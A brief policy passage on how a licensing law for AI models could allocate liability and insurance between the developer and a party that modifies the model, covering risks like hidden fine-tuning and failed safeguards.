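A licensing law could let companies decide by contract who bears the risks that the modifier controls, such as hidden fine-tuning or false statements about a product's purpose. It could also bar the developer from passing on losses caused by its own failure to maintain an approved safeguard. If the law required insurance, it could make the developer check that the modifier's policy covered the indemnity before allowing the modification to run.
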